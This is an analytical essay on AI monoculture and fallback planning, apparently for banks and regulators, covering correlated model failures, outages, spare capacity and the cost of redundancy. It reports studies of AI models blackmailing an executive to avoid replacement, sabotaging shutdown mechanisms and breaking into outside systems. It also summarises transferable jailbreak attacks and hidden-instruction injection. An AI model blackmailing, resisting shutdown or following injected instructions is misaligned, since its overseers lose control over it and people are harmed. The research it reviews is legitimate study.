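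In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like one oracle with some noise, but the correlation is less informative than it looks.

But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. Suppose two people independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer to half the questions is yes. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both errors, and the random picks add 1/12 to each, so the correlation is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore little evidence that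 the models share errors. They probably do share some, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### What the trading study found

The clearest comparison of capability with provider comes from a study of simulated trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, and analysts' opinions. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

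More capable pairs behaved more alike. The pair's average capability and whether it shared a provider together explained 47 or 58 per cent of the variation between pairs, depending on the test of capability. Capability was a strong predictor in both cases, and a shared provider made no statistically significant difference. If ρ is the average correlation between N models and σ² the variance of one model's remainder, the variance of their average is

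(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010 and the variance of a single model at 0.021. Even an unlimited number of such models could therefore remove only about half of that variance.

These remainders aren't necessarily errors. Two sensible traders might both buy less when prices are volatile, and this method would count that as correlated behaviour. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the usual significance tests understate the uncertainty. With only seven models, the study could easily miss a moderate effect of sharing a provider. Elliot Kim and colleagues found such an effect in a far larger sample, so a bank probably gains something by choosing a different company. Both studies suggest it will gain less if it chooses the most capable rival.

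A second experiment by Ross and colleagues more closely resembles the regulator's flaw. They put one model at a time into a simulated market and gave it eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling traders to use a lower one. With neutral comments, every order from all three models pushed the price towards the true value. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 per cent for a Gemini 2.0 Flash model, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 42 per cent for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing Claude with Gemini would therefore have reduced the damage but not eliminated it.

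### Whether one attack works on several models

A regulator worried about attackers needs to know how many different attacks it takes to break all the models on offer. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a measure of this. The score is k/M, where M is the number of models in a pool and k is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of them. If the chosen share is all of a pool of eight models, the score is 1/8 when one attack breaks them all and 1 when each model needs its own attack.

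Finding the exact minimum number of attacks needed to break every model is too slow, so the researchers used a program that searches for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. They used it to test whether distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, makes the models' weaknesses overlap. The attacks were strings of text added to harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether the replies were harmful. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in a pool.

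| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five providers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Some of the fall could be because individual models became easier to break. But in a third pool, of ten small models, the score for breaking 85 per cent of the pool fell by 15 per cent, while the models' individual resistance to attack fell by only 5.3 per cent. The models' weaknesses were therefore overlapping more.

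The attackers could inspect the inner workings of these open models, which helps in finding attacks. The search can also miss better attacks, so the true numbers may be lower than those in the table. The bank would probably switch to commercial models behind extra filters, and the study doesn't measure how much those models' weaknesses overlap.

Older evidence suggests the overlap varies widely. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks worked on more than 80 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 but only about 2 per cent of those to Claude 2. Developers have since changed their defences, but such a large gap shows why one estimate of r can't be used for every pair of models. When the American government acted against Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic claimed that rival models had the same capability,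 which in effect meant that r was high.

### Why separately built models are alike

Providers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models inherit the same gaps and mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how shared training data makes models fail together. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but sound source of income, and a bank trains a model on 1,000 past cases. The chance that no such applicant is among them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Two models trained on those same cases would therefore both miss the group about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent if each had its own 1,000 cases.

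If the 1,000 shared cases miss the group, a second model trained on them has the same gap as the first, whereas increasing the shared cases to 5,000 cuts the chance of missing the group to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with failures caused by chance during training, such as the random starting point. Under certain conditions, training several models on the same data makes it much less likely that all of them fail in this way. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers. Modern language models are trained on far more text, but rare cases are still rare in that text.

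Providers also use similar methods after the initial training. Most reward their models for answers that people prefer, and if raters at different companies like the same confident or agreeable style, the models learn the same bad habits. Ross and colleagues mention this as a possible reason capable models behave alike. Another possible reason is that better models find the same patterns in the world, though other researchers dispute that. No one has yet tested either explanation decisively.

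Distillation connects models more directly. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on the outputs of its R1 model, and hobbyists have done the same with outputs attributed to Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that their attacks worked so well on GPT-3.5 because one of the open models they had used was trained on ChatGPT's replies. A supplier's list of the models inside its product wouldn't show such a connection.

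A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This happened only when the two models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, so a bank whose suppliers build their own base models has some protection.

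The software around models can also cause them to share a fault. Two good models may both follow a hidden instruction if the same connector passes it to them without marking it as untrusted. Repairing the connector would then be better than withdrawing either model. Providers may also use the same cloud companies and chips, though problems there mostly cause outages.

### Whether dangerous behaviour is shared

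In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each reported that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. With four companies involved, it's hard to attribute the incidents to one developer's training. If a regulator required any provider with such an incident to withdraw its models, the bank would probably lose its substitute along with its main model, and r would be close to 1.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that the models share an internal cause. Companies often test agents' hacking skills by giving them a target and rewarding them for getting in, and if the test environment has a security flaw, any capable agent may get out. The coupling factor could then be the way companies build tests. We also can't compare rates from the reports, because they don't include how many similar tests each company ran without trouble. And we can't tell from them what the same models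 would do with a loan file, when nobody has asked them to attack anything.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers in the same scenario, set in a fictional company. Emails showed the model that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and all four models are now old. Still, a bank that switched from one of these four to another to avoid this behaviour would have gained little.

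The shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues had a different result. Some of their 13 models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in most runs, while others rarely or never did. For that fault, a bank could have found a safe substitute by testing. Models from different providers therefore share some dangerous behaviours but not others, and a bank can't tell which from the providers' names.

### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

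If capable models share many faults, having several of them may be less valuable than critics of monoculture assume. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about hiring. They note that mathematical arguments for using many algorithms usually assume independent errors, and they call that assumption implausible because the algorithms are trained on overlapping data and given the same CVs. Human recruiters share biases too. For withdrawal, this means that r is above zero even in a market with many suppliers.

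Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm leaves no more people jobless than separate ones would, because the number of jobs is fixed and anyone wrongly rejected leaves a place for somebody else. They extend this to lending and college admissions, where money and places are also roughly fixed, and leave medicine and criminal justice, which work differently from hiring, to later research. The argument doesn't apply to withdrawing a model, because when every employer loses the same model at once, other employers don't pick up the work that each one stops doing.

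Most of their discussion of fairness also concerns only who gets a limited opportunity. They ask whether a single algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group, whether the same people lose out year after year, and whether everyone deserves some chance of a job. The answers may matter a great deal to rejected applicants, but they don't affect how much disruption switching off a model would cause.

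Their discussion of gaming is more relevant. If there is only one algorithm, a trick that fools it works everywhere, but if there are many, a candidate can pick the easiest one to fool. Much the same is true of attacks on banks. An attack that succeeds against a shared model can reach every bank, while a variety of models lets the attacker look for the weakest, though a success there reaches fewer customers.

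Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. In their simulations, people choose repeatedly between options of unknown quality and always take the one that has done best so far. If everyone shares the same information, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. Groups that don't share information with each other make this mistake less often, and Hedden and Raghavan prove this for a long enough period. A similar problem arises with substitute models. If every bank uses the leading model, nobody learns how well the others handle loan files, and a regulator has to guess their quality and faults.

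Their proposed remedy is an ensemble, a single system that combines the judgments of several algorithms. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, averaging the employers' separate estimates led to slightly better hires than letting each employer use its own. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. An ensemble could also help a bank facing the withdrawal of a model. If one model had a fault the others lacked, the bank could remove it and keep using the rest. That works only if the bank can remove each model separately and has tested the ensemble without it. If one provider runs the whole ensemble, an order against that provider stops every part at once.

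## What a working fallback needs

Suppose the provider of the bank's loan agent withdraws the model while 200 loan files are half finished. The bank has a fallback if it has already chosen another model, an older system or a manual procedure to take over. It still has to move the work across, and that move can go wrong at every stage.

### The changeover, step by step

Somebody first has to recognise that the model has been withdrawn and decide to switch. During an outage, waiting is often sensible because the provider's engineers are already working on a repair. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the law required the withdrawal of June 2026, so Anthropic could not repair it, and that existing continuity plans had not covered such a case. A bank that has planned only for outages could lose its first day waiting. It needs a named person who can order the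 switch and a limit on how long that person waits for news.

Error messages can also be misleading. According to OpenAI (2026), a fault on 2 June 2026 made its coding product Codex reject requests with the code that normally means a customer has sent too many. Software usually responds to that code by slowing down and trying again, but in this case it should have switched to the fallback.

The bank then has to stop the work in progress. When a chatbot fails, users lose a conversation, but an agent's failure also disrupts the processes it was managing (The Next Web, 2026). The loan agent may have released a payment without recording it, so a substitute that restarts the file could pay twice. Engineers prevent this by giving each action a unique number, so that the bank's systems ignore repeats, and by saving a record after every completed step.

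How the bank stops the agent depends on why the model is being withdrawn. After a contract dispute, the agent can finish the files it has open. If attackers can control it through hidden instructions, the bank should cut off its access to accounts at once. The substitute shouldn't rely on the old model's notes, because they may contain what the attacker wrote. It has to restart from the last step that a person or an ordinary program checked.

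Redirecting requests to a substitute is quick if the bank already has an account, a high enough usage limit and software that can switch. Opening an account on the day the substitute is needed may not work. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* describes a surge in demand in spring 2025 that intermittently prevented many people from creating accounts or logging in over three days. When several AI services failed together on 3 September 2026, Google's developer service had trouble with newly created access keys in particular, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

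Redirected traffic can also overload whatever receives it. If software retries every failed request three times, a service that is failing completely gets four times its usual traffic. OpenAI describes a small version of this in its own systems. A cloud company took one copy of a database offline for maintenance, the requests moved to the remaining copies, and automatic retries added to the load until requests failed. OpenAI (2026) reports that a routing change on 14 July 2026 sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, causing about 40 minutes of errors. The usual remedies are to limit retries, wait longer after each one, and move traffic in stages.

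The substitute may not have enough capacity for all of the bank's work. The bank could then keep checking for fraud and finish the loans due that week, but leave routine summaries for later. Practitioners in IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* advise firms to rank their workflows by importance beforehand, so that they don't have to do it during an emergency. Providers also have to choose what to serve when capacity runs short. On 10 February 2026, demand for one group of paid ChatGPT models exceeded capacity for about 105 minutes, and OpenAI refused some requests so that it could serve others. It also moved in extra capacity, but some of that was incompatible and caused further errors.

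A substitute model may answer promptly but badly, and a monitor that only checks whether the service is running won't detect this. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls this silent degradation. It recommends deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure, and testing the model on cases whose right answers the firm already knows. A model that makes a serious error in 1 per cent of files has about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 300 files (0.99³⁰⁰), so the bank needs about 300 files without a serious error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. If loan officers can check 50 files a day, that takes six working days, unless the bank has already run the substitute on old files.

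Returning to the original model when it comes back can cause a second failure. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in and out of a region. Service began to recover at 11:16 a.m., but then the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic activated and blocked requests. Full recovery took another three hours, according to OpenAI (2026).

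The model may also have changed while it was unavailable. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards, so its customers' old test results no longer fully applied. If the bank stays with the substitute instead, it needs a new fallback, because its old one is now its main model.

### Five kinds of fallback

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for the loan agent. They apply only if the bank has already finished approval and testing, which would otherwise take weeks or months.

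| Fallback | Speed | Quality | Reasons for withdrawal it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model that already handles some files | Seconds to minutes | Known from daily use | A ban on the first provider, its bankruptcy, a contract dispute, a fault in its models | A fault that both models share |
| A rival's model, ready but idle | Hours to days | Known only from the last test | The same | A shared fault, or other customers taking the capacity first |
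| The same provider's older model | Minutes to hours | Usually a little lower | A fault in the new model | A ban on the provider, its bankruptcy, or a fault in both versions |
| An open-weight model on the bank's own machines | Minutes if it is running, months if the bank has to buy machines | Often lower on hard tasks | The loss of any provider, including the model's developer | A fault in the open model |
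| A non-AI procedure | Minutes for software rules, hours or days for staff | Good on simple cases, slow or crude on the rest | Any fault in AI models | The loss of the staff or the old software |

A security specialist told IT Brew that customers should ideally be able to switch in seconds. That's realistic only if the rival's model is already running. The bank might send it a tenth of its files every day, which keeps the account, prompts and permissions in use and lets loan officers learn what mistakes it makes. The bank would still need to reserve capacity, because switching would give the second model ten times as much work. An idle model is cheaper, but its provider may change or retire it between tests, and nobody at the bank will notice until they need it.

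When the government forced Fable 5 out of service, an older model from the same provider was an adequate fallback. Developers could switch to Opus 4.8, and Hua could measure little loss from the switch. A fallback from the same provider would not have helped the Los Angeles school district, which introduced a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. By July, IT Brew reports, the company that built Ed had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was off. Providers also eventually retire older models, so this kind of fallback is temporary.

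A firm can fall back on a non-AI procedure after almost any problem with a model, but only if it has maintained the procedure. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a firm that replaces its software rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm maintains the rules, it can return to them with cruder results, and the paper calls its dependence "degradable". If it has discarded them, the dependence is "irreducible", and the firm loses the service when it loses the model. A firm with an AI assistant for customers can fall back on its call centre, but it will be tempted to cut the staff below the number it would need to handle customers without the assistant.

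### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained numbers inside it, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy. No provider or government can remotely switch off a copy on the bank's own machines. But getting enough machines can be a serious obstacle. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the model needs more memory to process loan files.

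The best recent comparison with closed models is about hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint assessment by British and American government institutes in July 2026, which included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In another test on 41 weaknesses in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

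These figures exaggerate what a bank would lose, because the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards and ordinary customers can't do that. Hacking is also an unusually hard test of long, independent work. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were only about three months behind on average on a broader index of ability. That estimate is a year old. Both findings could be right, because an open model may handle most loan files well and still fail much more often on tasks with dozens of dependent steps. The bank needs to know whether the open model is good enough for its work, and it can't learn that from an overall lag in months.

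Open weights are a good fallback because of their independence, but that independence is a problem when the open model itself is at fault. Its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it. A regulator can order banks and cloud companies to stop using the model but can't recall every copy. The assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If a regulator withdraws a closed model because criminals use it for hacking, they could continue with an equally capable open model. A policy that encouraged powerful open models as fallbacks could make one provider easier to shut down while putting some of the danger beyond anyone's control.

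Woodward and Rogoyski add that Chinese companies now lead in open models and that Beijing could restrict future releases. The bank's existing copy would still work but would fall further behind newer models each year.

### How much spare capacity is enough

A substitute also needs spare capacity, the computing power that remaining providers can bring into use when another provider's model is withdrawn. Suppose the lost provider handled a share s of all use. The others normally handle 1 − s and now have to take on s as well, so if they divide it in proportion to their size, each needs headroom of

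s / (1 − s).

With n equal providers, s is 1/n and the headroom is 1/(n − 1).

| Market | Share lost | Headroom each remaining provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 10% | 11% |
| Four equal providers | 25% | 33% |
| Three equal providers | 33% | 50% |
| Two equal providers | 50% | 100% |
| Menlo Ventures' 2026 shares, without Anthropic | 55% | 122% |
| One provider with most of the market | 80% | 400% |

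The row based on Menlo's figures is only a rough guide because it uses shares of spending, and a dollar buys more computing from some providers than from others. Providers also need this headroom at the busiest hour of the day, because machines that are idle only at night can handle work that can wait but can't support a hospital's morning clinic.

If customers run at reduced function, keeping only the most important quarter of their work going, the headroom needed falls to a quarter, from 400 per cent to 100 per cent in the last row. Falling back on the same provider's older model may need no extra capacity, since the machines that ran the withdrawn model can run the old one. A ban on the provider is much harder to absorb because its machines stop too. Rivals could perhaps rent them, but they would have to install their own software first, and OpenAI's trouble in February suggests that capacity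 isn't always interchangeable even within one company.

Power grid operators follow a similar rule, the N−1 criterion, which requires enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of the largest single power station or connection. In continental Europe they hold reserves against a loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. That is affordable because it's about 1 per cent of what the grid carries. Applying the same rule to AI would mean covering the loss of a provider with 55 per cent of the market, which would be far more expensive unless the market became less concentrated.

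The rule also fails if several units stop together. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators disconnected within minutes. The grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts but had only about 1,000 in reserve, so automatic equipment cut off more than a million customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

### Separate providers on shared machines

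AI services can also fail at the same time. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed about 80 minutes later. Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. If each service were down 1 per cent of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. Outages are more common in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, so overlap is less surprising than this calculation suggests. Still, 93 minutes is long enough to suspect a common cause.

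Claude and Grok share some machines. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed its outage on a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic is one of those partners and rents all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, also in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic mentioned infrastructure problems, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* notes that it had not said whether they were connected with SpaceXAI's. The timing makes a connection plausible. A bank that kept Grok as a fallback for Claude may therefore have depended on the same building for both.

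OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's failure to a routing error. Some people on X suggested that users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but Mathrubhumi (2026) found no verified evidence for that. The large cloud companies reported no trouble that day.

The clearest record of users overwhelming a rival comes from 2 March 2026, when Claude failed for several hours under what Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes as a surge of new users. Many were boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. They left by choice while ChatGPT was still working, so a compulsory withdrawal of ChatGPT could send far more people to Claude in a single day. During an earlier ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours, searches for alternatives jumped, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*, though searches don't show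 how many people switched.

Providers can share network services too. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. The bank can create the same weakness by sending all its requests through one routing layer, because it loses access to both models if that layer fails. A product that uses several models may still have problems when some of them fail. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from multiple providers, also had problems on 3 September and blamed Grok and Claude, IBTimes Australia reports.

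These links increase the headroom a fallback needs. If two of four equal providers depend on one data centre, its failure removes half the market, and the other two need 100 per cent headroom instead of 33. Withdrawing one model can also reduce the capacity of another. If a government barred SpaceXAI and closed its data centres, Claude would lose capacity just as Grok's users needed a replacement.

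### Why an untested fallback should not count

*The AI Resilience Gap* calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has written it down but no longer has the people or skills to carry it out. Ticong suggests taking the main model out of a workflow for a while to see whether employees can finish the same task without having to ask for new access, rebuild prompts or wait for engineers. This test can expose problems with logins, software compatibility, transferring the agent's context, permissions or staff training.

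If each of those five things has a 90 per cent chance of working, and they fail independently, all five work only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). In the invented $10 million example, a working substitute cuts the cost of withdrawal from $300 million to $95 million. With a 59 per cent chance that the substitute works, the expected cost is about $179 million and the threshold is 17.9 per cent. If drills raise each of the five chances to 99 per cent, the fallback works 95 per cent of the time, the expected cost falls to $105 million, and the threshold falls to 10.5 per cent.

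An untested fallback is worth something on average, but nobody knows whether its chance of working is 5, 59 or 95 per cent. A bank that counts on it may lay off the loan officers who could have done the work by hand, and a regulator may order a shutdown expecting a $95 million loss and cause a $300 million one.

No company seems to have published the results of a drill in which it took away its main AI model, so the evidence comes from other kinds of software. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, accidentally deleted a live database. The company then found that none of its five backup or replication methods was working reliably. It recovered from a copy that somebody happened to have made six hours earlier.

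Netflix switches off its own servers at random during working hours, a practice called chaos testing. In September 2014, its cloud supplier had to restart many machines for an urgent security repair. This restarted 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of those failed to come back, but the company reported no interruption for its customers. This is Netflix's own account, and replacing a server with an identical one is much easier than replacing a model. Trout and colleagues nevertheless recommend that insurers use chaos testing, where it applies, when they assess AI agents.

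Drills can also affect whether anyone is willing to use a fallback. As Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange planned to close its trading floor and continue electronically, under arrangements it had made in advance. It dropped the plan within hours, partly because trading firms were uneasy about relying on a system many of them had not tested. US stock trading stopped for two days. A regulator who has watched a substitute model do a full day's work has less reason to be uneasy about relying on it.

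Real outages provide some unplanned practice in using the fallback. Based on users' complaints, IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports 51 days of serious disruption to AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6 a year earlier. Growing use probably explains part of the rise. The bank could record which work moved to the fallback on each of those days and which work waited.

Outages are usually too short to test a long withdrawal, and any test results go out of date whenever the bank changes the agent or a provider updates a model. If the bank practises switching alone, its substitute has plenty of spare capacity because no other bank is switching that day. Many large customers would have to practise on the same day to show whether there would be enough capacity in a real withdrawal, with the providers measuring how much of the extra work they could take.

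## What redundancy costs and who pays

A bank that keeps a fallback pays for it every year, though it may not need it for a decade. Suppose the bank spends $1 million a year on the model behind its loan agent and wants a second provider ready to take over. The table lists the extra costs, some of which fall on other people.

| Cost | Best available number |
|---|---|
| Idle computing capacity | About $420,000 a year to keep one copy of a large open-weight model ready |
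| Second integration and testing | About $213 in fees to run a large test on one model, plus perhaps 60 days of staff time |
| A weaker model | A loss of 1.4 percentage points in Hua's study of programmers, possibly zero |
| A dearer model | 10 per cent on the bill if a tenth of the work goes to a model at twice the price |
| Lost volume discounts | No standard figure, because large customers negotiate privately |
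| More places where data can leak | No standard figure |
| Duplicated research | No standard figure for AI, but about $2.8 billion in planned spending to develop a second fighter engine |

### Where the numbers come from

The idle copy is of Kimi K3. Holding it in memory takes about 18 chips, so the bank would probably rent three servers with eight chips each. The yearly cost assumes a price of $2 per chip per hour. Several banks could share the servers and split the bill, but they might all need them on the same day. A bank that relies on a commercial provider instead needs that provider to have spare capacity. The amount needed ranges from 11 per cent of normal use in a market of ten equal firms to several times normal use in a very concentrated one. Providers rarely disclose how much spare capacity they keep.

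The bank would pay little in fees to test a second model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put more than 12,000 questions to 13 leading models for $2,772 in *LLMRouterBench*. Staff time costs far more. Adapting a prompt by hand takes 60 person-days by Venkataraman and colleagues' figure, or $60,000 at $1,000 a day. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), tool-calling formats also still need adapting for each provider, and switching can become harder even as prices fall. The bank has to repeat much of this work whenever either provider replaces its model.

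If a share w of the work goes to a model that costs k times as much, the bill rises by w(k − 1) times its original amount. The value of k depends heavily on the type of model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models.

The cost of data leaks is harder to estimate. If each provider has a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one rises to almost 2 per cent with two providers. But if each loan file goes to only one of them, the expected number of leaked files stays the same. The bigger worry is that both agents can read the bank's accounts, which gives attackers two ways in. Each provider also has suppliers that can leak data. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and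 email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used.

Two companies that each train a leading model duplicate much of each other's research, and customers pay for some of it. In Du's data, a model that cost 10 per cent more to train is typically priced about 4 per cent higher. But rivals do this research anyway to win customers, so one bank's decision to keep a fallback model adds almost nothing to it. The duplication would become a real cost of redundancy if a government had to pay to keep a second developer in business.

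### What several models save on ordinary days

A bank with several models can send each task to the cheapest one that does it well enough, which engineers call routing. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, work out how much this could save. If the expensive model costs ρ times as much per request as the cheap one, and a share φ of requests still needs it, the bill falls by a factor of

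R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

Suppose one model costs 25 times as much as another. If 5 per cent of requests go to the expensive model and the rest to the cheaper one, the bill is about an eleventh of what it would be if the expensive model handled them all. In results published by others, Elbakoury and colleagues report, costs fell to between about half and a fifth of the original.

The formula assumes that hard requests are no longer than easy ones. If each hard request uses τ times as much text, the factor becomes

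R = (1 − φ + φτ) / ((1 − φ)/ρ + φτ).

If a fifth of the bank's loan files need the expensive model and each is three times as long as the others, the bill falls by a factor of only 2.2. It hardly falls at all if the router, the software that chooses the model, can't identify the hard files. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model is right 90 per cent of the time and an expensive one 99 per cent. A router that can't identify the hard requests has to send 89 per cent of all requests to the expensive model to be right 98 per cent of the time, which saves about a tenth.

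High average accuracy can also hide a serious failure. A cheap model could be right on 99 per cent of loan files and wrong on every file from a small group, such as applicants with seasonal work. Attackers might also learn to write documents that steer a file to the weaker model.

Li and colleagues tested several routing methods, with disappointing results. No single model was best at everything, so a perfect router would have gained a lot. But several methods, including OpenRouter's commercial router, did no better than always using the best single model, and didn't reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The comparison was hard on the routers because Li and colleagues picked the best single model after seeing all the results, which a bank can't do. They also left out tests that had become too easy for leading models, which are where a cheap model would save the most.

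A router that works well may still leave the bank without a fallback. Many providers sell both cheap and expensive models, so the bank can get much of the saving without a second provider. And a cheap model that handles routine summaries may not be able to handle the hard files when the expensive model is withdrawn.

A second provider should also help the bank negotiate. Du finds that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years. The trend changed in May 2024, which Du attributes to competition, though a statistical break shows only when the trend changed. Prices of the most capable models did not fall steadily.

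*State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, finds almost no relation between a model's price and how much customers use it, and concludes that closed providers keep their pricing power for critical work. The models differ in quality as well as price, so the comparison doesn't show how many customers would leave if one provider raised its prices. But it gives little reason to expect large discounts on the models that are hardest to replace, such as a top model that a bank needs for its loan agent.

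Better bargaining may not lower the total price either. In the earlier two-year example of lock-in, changing provider would cost the bank $60,000, so the provider could charge $160,000 in the second year after charging only $40,000 in the first. If a ready fallback cuts the cost of changing to $10,000, the second-year price can't exceed $110,000. But the provider then has less future profit to compete for, so the first-year price rises to $90,000. The bank pays $200,000 in both cases. It gains from the fallback only if competition for new customers was too weak to give it the full first-year discount.

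### When readiness pays for itself

These everyday savings reduce the net cost of readiness but probably don't cover all of it. The rest is justified only if it is worth paying as insurance. In the invented $10 million example, a substitute cuts the cost of a withdrawal by $205 million, from $300 million to $95 million. With one withdrawal every five years, readiness is worth up to $41 million a year to all the users together, or about 1.1 per cent of the $3.65 billion that the service is worth to them each year.

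The value depends heavily on how often withdrawals happen and whether the fallback works. The last column uses the 59 per cent chance from the earlier example of an untested fallback.

| Average time between withdrawals | Yearly value if the fallback always works | Yearly value if it works 59% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $102.5 million | $60.5 million |
| 5 years | $41 million | $24 million |
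| 10 years | $20.5 million | $12 million |
| 20 years | $10.3 million | $6 million |

In the five-year case, drills that raise the chance of success from 59 to 95 per cent add almost $15 million a year in value. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the substitute shares the fault and has to be shut down too, the value falls from $41 million to $20.5 million.

Nobody knows how often withdrawals will happen. The American government ordered two in the first half of 2026, but both involved Anthropic, and one unusual year isn't enough to estimate a rate.

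The $41 million also includes only withdrawals that would have happened without a substitute. At a 20 per cent probability of harm, the regulator acts only if there is a substitute, and acting gains the $105 million calculated earlier. One such case every five years adds $21 million a year, raising the value of readiness to $62 million a year.

### Why firms buy too little

Suppose 1,000 identical firms use the service, and keeping a substitute ready costs each of them $50,000 a year. Two scares occur every five years. In one, the evidence is so strong that the regulator withdraws the model even if the firms have no substitutes. In the other, the probability of harm is 20 per cent, so the regulator withdraws the model only if they do.

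A firm that prepares for a withdrawal while the others don't spends $50,000 a year to save $205,000 once every five years, or $41,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to prepare. Its preparation lowers the total cost of a withdrawal from $300 million to $299.8 million, which is too little to change the regulator's decision. About half the firms would have to be ready before the regulator would act on the weaker evidence.

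The table compares the yearly totals if none of the firms are ready with those if all of them are.

| | No firm is ready | Every firm is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals in five years | 1 | 2 |
| Firms' losses from withdrawals | $60 million | $38 million |
| Cost of staying ready | $0 | $50 million |
| Expected harm from the model left running | $40 million | $0 |
| Total | $100 million | $88 million |

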